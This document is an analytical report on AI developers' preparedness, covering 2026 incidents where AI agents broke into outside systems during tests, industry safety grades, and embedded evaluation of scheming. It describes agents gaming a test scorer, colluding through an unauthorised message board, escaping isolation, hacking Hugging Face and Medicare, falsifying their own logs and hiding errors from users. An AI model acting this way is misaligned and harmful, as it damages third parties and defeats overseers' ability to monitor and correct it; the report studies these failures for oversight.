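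The choice depends on how bad and how reversible the possible harm is, so different models can have different rules. If a model's worst plausible failure is a costly but repairable breach, it's reasonable to expect some evidence of danger before restricting it. If the model might help to make a pathogen or escape its developer's control, the calculation favours caution even when p is small. The weakness is that somebody has to decide which kind of model it is, often from the same inconclusive tests.

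Both camps want policies that produce better evidence. A limited release to vetted users can show how a model behaves in real work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. The release provides much less evidence about criminal misuse, because vetting keeps out the people most likely to attempt it.

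## What the incidents of 2026 showed about the developers

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered computer systems that they had no permission to use. Nobody planned these incidents, so they are good evidence of how ready the companies were in practice. For each one, an outsider can ask whether the developer noticed, stopped the model, told the people affected and changed its own practices. A company with an excellent safety framework on paper can still do badly on all of these.

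### The attack on Hugging Face

The best documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what had happened and what it was changing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), released the same day, examined why the agents attacked the platform and how they worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

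The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, so a safety review that looked only at planned releases would have missed it.

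OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them began to communicate through a shared internal server, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results would help the group. About 700 agents joined the attack.

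Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to cheat, and within hours they could work out the answer to any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

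OpenAI gives more weight to a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for the answers online. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to fool the scorer. On both explanations, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. They understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the board when the attack began still joined in. Teaching the models the rules would therefore not have been enough.

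The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. On 19 July agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

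The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions to mislead the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small trials. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs or different logs, but as written they are hard to reconcile. Whether the attempts affected those logs matters because OpenAI now relies more heavily on such logs to catch misbehaviour.

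### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had its first clear warning 46 days before the attack. On 26 May, agents in training accessed the internet without permission, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were communicating through the shared server and using it to move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

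On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the server. The next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The company rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not see why it mattered. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen one in May. Suspicious activity is harder for on-call staff to interpret during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. Still, somebody who had seen all three signals together would have had good reason to stop.

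OpenAI's monitoring also missed the attack while it was under way. Hugging Face caught it with the help of its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. It then announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked them, so they used an openly available model on their own computers.

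On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm finally went off at OpenAI, because agents were now attacking its own systems. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

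OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff did receive the alarm of 27 June and let the run continue. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

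Nearly all of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could confirm what the agents did but not why the company failed to stop them, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

### How long the developers took to find out and tell

| Incident | Date | Developer found out | Developer or victim disclosed it | Delay from the event |
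|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 9 days to discovery, 10 to OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC) | By 12 August | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September | Up to 54 days to discovery, 83 to notification, 97 to publication |
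| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | 91 to 120 days from the earliest breach |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | – | By 24 September | – |
| Meta model hacks real systems in testing | – | – | By 26 August | – |
| OpenAI agent gets past internet limits in training | 20 September | – | By 25 September | At most 5 days |
| OpenAI agent hacks New South Wales government system | Week before 6 October | – | To the state government within 48 hours | About 2 days at most |

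The delay in reporting the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is the longest that can be calculated precisely from the known dates. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and took some from there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but waited at least 29 days after that date to tell anyone in Australia. In those four weeks, the company published its report on Hugging Face and released GPT-6 Astra.

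It then sent an email, at 2.42 am, to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived, so part of the delay was the Australian government's. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

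Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that he explained the email by saying staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical people.

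OpenAI went public one day after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but took at least 29 days to notify Australia of the Medicare breach. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police, whereas nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. The delay may partly reflect the work involved, since the Medicare breach turned up in a review of billions of agent runs, which would have been slow to sort through. Two cases can't prove that OpenAI tells people sooner when they are about to find out anyway, but a third case fits that pattern.

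OpenAI agents had also targeted a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial, as Fortune reports it, does not address the claim about executives. OpenAI also said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which is a reasonable complaint, but a company can warn a website's owner without one.

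Less is known about the other developers. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Axios reports that Meta also admitted its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests.

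The table's date for Google comes from *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the local Ukrainian news site bzh.life. It reports that a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Jose and Thomas confirm that Google had disclosed an incident by 24 September but do not say when it happened.

### Faults that recur

The most common mistake was assuming that a test environment was isolated. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a server that did, and Anthropic had misconfigured some of its evaluations. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, an agent in a training run bypassed them and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused further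 work with its most capable models.

OpenAI also depended too much on one shared server, which was meant to supply the agents with software packages while reducing their direct access to the internet. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the server's makers had not designed it to stop users from communicating with one another. The agents used it to communicate and to get online, so one weak component broke their isolation from both each other and the internet. In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that its controls had to be stronger and more independent of one another.

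Outsiders often discovered the incidents first, or might never have discovered them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but it is an AI company with unusual technical resources. Services Australia did not know it had been breached, and Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Six sets of independent investigators found that OpenAI agents had used more than ten websites that the company had not disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

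OpenAI's training had encouraged some of the behaviour. When a tool was missing or broken, agents sometimes completed the task by probing the systems around them, and training rewarded them for it. OpenAI later found that this probing had increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. The training records already contained this evidence, but OpenAI did not look for it until after the attack.

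Other developers have had similar problems. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has the most incidents in the table partly because it has published the most detail. A developer that has reported none may have better controls, or it may not have searched for incidents. Anthropic told the Sydney hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites.

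### What the companies can say in their defence

Several of these tests ran without safeguards on purpose. To find out how dangerous a model is, a developer has to remove the filters that would hide its abilities. Customers never get the model in that form. After the attack, OpenAI tested how readily its models would break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that customers use, the rate was less than a hundredth of that in the research set-up. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but the difference between the two set-ups is large.

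They are evidence about OpenAI's products, whereas the attack came from a model in internal use. Once a company switches off a model's built-in safeguards, it relies entirely on external containment, which failed in this case. The defence also fits the Medicare case less well. That agent lacked the usual safeguards too, but it was researching medical spending, which gave it no reason to hack anything.

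The damage was modest. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, and the Medicare portal held aggregated statistics, with no patient histories or bank details. But OpenAI's controls did little to limit the damage. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped early on 12 July, when a large number of runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The damage was also limited because the agents were only trying to pass a test. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last such warning.

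The companies did publish a good deal. OpenAI's report contains embarrassing details that no outsider could have discovered, including the decision of 27 June, and the company gave Wijk and colleagues more than 1,000 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. Critics who punish every disclosure may teach other developers to keep quiet. The investigators worried about this and say it influenced some of their choices in drafting and editing their report, though they stand by their conclusions.

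OpenAI has also changed its practice. It now monitors models in real time during tests, which Kwon said allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about a new hack within 48 hours. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), it is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Going from 83 days to two is an improvement in detection and disclosure, but the new hack and the escape of 20 September are evidence that OpenAI had not yet solved containment.

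### Rehearsals for a worse incident

By October 2026 the leading developers were preparing for much more serious incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an Axios report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as financial services, telecommunications, the internet, or power and water supplies. Many people in the industry reportedly expect a major incident within six to 12 months.

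The exercises also cover politics, including how to educate Congress after a major incident, when legislators would probably try to slow AI development or shut it down. The planners think such an attempt would face significant challenges. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said the company does not treat them as inevitable.

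Public accounts do not show whether power companies, banks or government agencies take part in the exercises, or whether any exercise has led a developer to change its plans. Developers have good reason to prepare to brief Congress, since legislators would need technical advice quickly. Doing so could also serve the developers' own interests, because the developer responsible for a disaster would be advising on the legal response to it.

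Talking through a scenario is also different from practising a response. In a practical drill, a company could raise an unexplained alarm during a real training run and see whether the engineer on call stops the run, how long that takes and who else hears about it. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company, but on 27 June its staff had already traced the alarm to a particular run, and they decided to let the run continue.

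## Grades given from public documents

Most outsiders cannot watch a developer respond to an alarm, but they can grade it using its policies, test reports and research, along with press coverage and court cases. The best-known grades of this kind appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which also published the Superintelligence Statement. This fourth edition, released in July, covers nine companies, and none got better than a C+.

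### From 37 indicators to one score

The institute's staff first collected evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific questions about a company's conduct. These include whether the company runs trials to measure how much its models help people cause harm, and whether employees can safely report concerns. The staff used information that was public by 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing policies.

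The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). Seven experts in AI research and governance read the evidence, and each gave every company a letter grade in each of the domains closest to their own expertise.

The indicators have no fixed weights and are not used directly in calculating the scores. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters, so two reviewers can agree on every fact and still give different grades. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, so a D, a D+ and a C- would give (1.0 + 1.3 + 1.7) / 3, or about 1.33.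 The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Anthropic got a C+ for risk assessment, a B- for current harms, a B- for its safety framework, a D+ for existential safety, a B for governance and a B+ for information sharing. Those letters give:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The institute reports 2.66. The difference is probably due to rounding, because the published letter grades are all consistent with rounding down. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 is graded C+, although it is only 0.04 short of a B-.

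| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
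| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | No |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, Mistral is French and the rest are American or American-owned. The table uses the grades on the institute's scorecard, which sometimes differ from those in its text. One passage gives OpenAI a C+, and another gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety, though the highest on the scorecard is a D+. The scorecard is probably right about OpenAI, since the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

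### What the existential-safety grade covers

Existential safety, the domain closest to AGI readiness, covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its first indicator is the company's strategy. Reviewers look for a technical plan that is highly likely to keep such a system aligned and under control, and for evidence that the company could detect a misaligned model and stop it from escaping. They also want to know when the company would halt development, how it would protect its systems from hostile states, and what would prevent insiders from using a superintelligence to seize political power.

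The second indicator is monitoring and control inside the company. A company earns credit for concrete measures tied to stated levels of capability, but not for general assurances or for research it has not promised to use. The other two indicators are the company's published safety research and its support for outside researchers through funding, mentoring or access to models.

The Future of Life Institute's staff found no published strategy at any of the nine companies that explained how it would keep AGI aligned or under control. None published a numerical bound on the chance that its controls would fail. Z.ai said that it had an internal strategy but had not made it public. The institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the others, with D grades, only because they had done more research and given more support to outsiders.

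Some reviewers also doubted that the companies were working on the right things. One objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". This seems too dismissive, since a developer that detects a dangerous tendency can decline to use the model. But detection helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff failed to do so on 27 June.

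### How the average hides a failure

Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all failed existential safety, but Meta still got a D+ overall and the other two each got a D-. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so a company can make up for having no plan to control AGI by doing better on watermarks or whistleblowing.

Anthropic would still have come first, with a C+, if the reviewers had given it zero for existential safety. If the institute rounds down, Anthropic's D+ in that domain means it scored at least 1.3 and below 1.7. A zero would have cut its overall score by between 0.22 and 0.28, to about 2.4.

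An average grade is reasonable for a customer who cares about privacy, honesty and incident response as well as extreme risks. For AGI readiness, a minimum grade in each domain would make more sense, because clearly labelling AI-generated images does not help stop a model from escaping its developer's control. If no company's overall grade could exceed its grade for existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

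### What changed between editions

The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies in six domains, according to the Future of Life Institute. The July 2025 edition graded seven companies. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the institute's own announcement, described incremental progress at some companies but dangerous gaps in assessing risks and controlling future systems.

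The institute graded eight companies in December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) quotes it as calling their practices "far short of emerging global standards". The leading companies' overall grades were about the same as they are now, and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that every company received a D or an F for existential safety. Grades in that domain did not clearly improve over seven months of rapid progress in capabilities.

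Small grade changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C could reflect a drop of as little as 0.02 points, if the institute used the same rounding in both editions. The institute also added two indicators in 2026, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. A company could therefore lose marks without changing anything. The reviewers did identify one real change for the worse: four of the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause.

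### Scoring the frameworks line by line

In a study first released in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed only the safety frameworks of 12 companies, leaving out research, test results and press coverage. They scored each framework on 65 criteria and published a reason and the relevant quotations for each of the 780 scores.

A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 per cent if it only acknowledges the criterion and 25 per cent if it partly addresses it. The higher scores are 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent, with 100 reserved for an exemplary commitment. A statement that the company "will" do something scores higher than one that it "may consider" doing it. On having an executive responsible for risk, Anthropic scored 75 per cent, three companies scored 25 per cent and the median was zero.

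The criteria carry different weights, which Stelling and colleagues set according to how much they thought each one mattered. If s is the score on a criterion and w its weight, the score for a dimension is usually:

dimension score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For a few criteria, a company can instead earn the marks by either of two routes, such as testing a model well itself or having outsiders do it. The four dimensions count equally. Anthropic scored 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing and evaluating them, 41 for treating them and 49 for governance:

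(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, or about 34 per cent

That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, the Emirati company G42 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the company's framework. The researchers disclose this in the study.

A framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap between this composite and the median was widest in governance, where the composite scored 75 per cent and the median was 20. Companies could close much of that gap without any scientific advance, for instance by appointing a risk officer and an internal auditor. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, the composite reached only 39 per cent, perhaps because the methods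 are still immature.

The companies' frameworks contained the least on searching for unknown dangers. They usually named two to four risks to watch for, and none committed its company to a process for finding new ones. None gave a probability or severity for the risks it named. For loss of control, most companies described open research directions instead of safeguards. These omissions matter more as models approach AGI, because more capable systems are more likely to create dangers that nobody has listed, and a developer that has lost control of a model can't wait for the research to finish.

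A company's rank depends heavily on which documents the graders choose to read. The institute puts Google DeepMind about 0.7 points ahead of Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead. Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's framework left more to the company's discretion. Google DeepMind gains in the institute's index because the reviewers also count its research and other published work.

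### Text and practice

A company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company with strong private safeguards and terse documents, however, would get a low grade. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume their reports are true. It could not grade the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades are averages of expert opinions, not the results of an audit.

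That summer's events were a hard test of the method. The institute had named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, using evidence it stopped collecting just over five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That evidence included OpenAI's account of a monitoring system that covered all its standard internal coding agents. The attack came from agents in a hacking test, and OpenAI's monitoring missed it. OpenAI had its first clear warning on 26 May, before the institute's cutoff, but no public document recorded it.

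The reviewers still found a relevant weakness. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company, and the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before that use began. The reviewers could tell from the documents that internal use was poorly examined, but they could not tell from documents alone that it was already going wrong.

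Stelling and colleagues defend reading only the text. They argue that a framework exists to make a company accountable, so it should contain anything important. California's SB 53 gives this argument some force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it's unclear what counts as one. The fine is small for companies with revenue in the billions, and only someone with access to internal records can establish whether a company has followed its framework.

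### Credit for disclosure

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the first five places. Meta, which according to Kulp was the only American company not to respond to the previous survey, answered this time and rose from sixth to fourth. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition and fell from fourth to seventh.

This does not prove that companies earned their marks by answering questions. Alibaba Cloud also rose from eighth to sixth without answering. Meta had published a fuller safety framework in April, and reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children. A company that takes safety seriously is also more likely to answer a survey about it. Removing the information-sharing domain would not change the order of the top four, but the other five domains also depend largely on what companies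 choose to reveal, and the institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Graders have good reason to mark down companies that publish nothing, since companies would have no reason to publish if graders assumed the best about those that didn't. This is less clearly fair to the Chinese companies, because firms in China respond more to draft laws and government standards than to their own voluntary promises. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this problem.

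Mistral objects that the index penalises its approach of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that customers can add the controls they need and that outsiders can scrutinise the models. Outsiders can indeed run tests on an open model that they cannot run on a closed one. However, Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework and had not done so, and releasing a model's weights does not excuse the company from explaining what it would do if its next model were dangerous. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

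### Who chose the graders

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, picked the reviewers. Axios notes that several of them, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether one or two harsh graders lowered a score.

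Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, which they need not do, going from an F to an A on both would raise the overall score by:

(2/10 × 4.0) / 6 ≈ 0.13

That is enough to swap the positions of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not to change the order of the leaders. Still, whether a company endorses a ban on its main project is an odd measure of how openly it shares information.

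A shared outlook probably affects the level of the grades more than their order. A reader who thinks the panel is a whole grade too harsh could raise every grade, turning Anthropic's D+ for existential safety into a C+, and the companies would stay in the same order. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave to reviewers, so sceptical readers can grade the companies themselves. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic and OpenAI first and gave low marks across the industry, but this is weak corroboration because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied some of the evidence.

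Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He runs the institute, so he is not a neutral source, but participation has grown since the early editions.

### What a good grade would mean

Both sets of graders tell companies how to improve. The institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to say which internal body can halt a deployment without executive approval. Companies could act on these useful recommendations within months, but neither set of graders claims that following all of its advice would make a company ready for AGI.

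The composite framework's score of 54 per cent reflects the best commitments companies have made so far, which could fall far short of what safety requires. Even a much higher score would not show that the commitments were sufficient, because Stelling and colleagues check whether a commitment exists, not its quality. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. The institute's reviewers can judge quality, but an A for safety frameworks means a comprehensive document with clear thresholds and strong accountability, and does not correspond to any level of risk.

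Low grades are easier to interpret than high ones. A company that has published no plan for controlling AGI has given outsiders no grounds for thinking it is ready, even if the panel grades harshly. When a company does publish a plan, reviewers without access to its models have to judge whether the plan would control them.

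## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Reviewers who have only a company's documents cannot find out how its staff respond to an alarm or what its next model is learning in training. Embedded evaluators might, because they have some access to the company's models, records and employees. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had announced programmes by mid-November, but Anthropic gave its main evaluator much freer access than OpenAI gave any of its own.

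### What tests of the finished model miss

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final checkpoint (the saved version that customers will get) just before its public release, and some had less than a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough.

The worst failures may happen while the company is using the model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might run an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. Outside evaluators would never have received a final checkpoint of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

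The danger also depends on how the company runs the model, which tests of the model alone cannot reveal. The company's monitoring may cover only some uses, and its staff may misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to address it.

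Testing only the final checkpoint also doesn't show how the model came to behave as it does. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Evaluators who can test versions saved at different points in training may be able to see when such a habit appeared and what the company was rewarding at the time. Apollo Research wants third parties to assess training runs, and how the developer responded to warning signs, as a standard part of AI safety.

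Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings other than the ones tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Working inside a company does not improve the tests, but an evaluator with access to internal records can compare the results with how the model behaved in ordinary work.

### A review from start to finish

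An embedded evaluation starts with an agreement on which claims to examine and, if it is useful, ends with a changed decision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) documents nearly every stage. METR relied on documents, written answers and interviews, so it had less access than an embedded evaluator would, but the stages are the same.

Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also claimed more broadly that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic's assessment did not cover criminal misuse, so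 METR's verdict did not either.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it and samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests. METR then asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. METR followed up on weak points, asking how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. It also had to rely on Anthropic to answer honestly, whereas an embedded evaluator could check some of the answers against the company's records.

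METR rated the evidence and reasoning behind each claim and said whether it agreed. It found no critical problems, meaning none severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory act on a misaligned "instinct" without writing down any reasoning, and the tests might not expose this. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

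METR also compared the public and private versions of the report. It checked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected a point on which METR and Anthropic disagreed. It found the redactions reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in training compute, but did not include the estimate.

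An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of METR's objections. But both models were already in use, so the findings could influence only what Anthropic did next.

### Claims that an evaluator can refute

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo wants embedded evaluators to verify or refute the developer's safety claims. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The proposal covers one danger, scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

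Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
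- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are much easier to refute than to verify. A single training environment that rewarded the model for dodging a monitor would refute the claim about training, and a single attempt to dodge one in the company's logs would refute the claim about internal use. To verify the claims, an evaluator would have to rule out such rewards in every environment and such attempts in every log.

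The claims also depend on one another. If the monitors miss most subversive reasoning, clean logs are weak evidence that the model never attempted subversion. Evaluators would therefore benefit from testing the monitors early, for example by staging attempts and counting how many the monitors catch.

The number of records is a further difficulty. Suppose that six evaluators each read 200 transcripts a day for 85 working days, or about four months. They would read 102,000. If the model attempted subversion in one run in a million, the chance that a random sample of that size contained even one attempt would be:

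1 − (1 − 0.000001)^102,000 ≈ 0.097, or about 10 per cent

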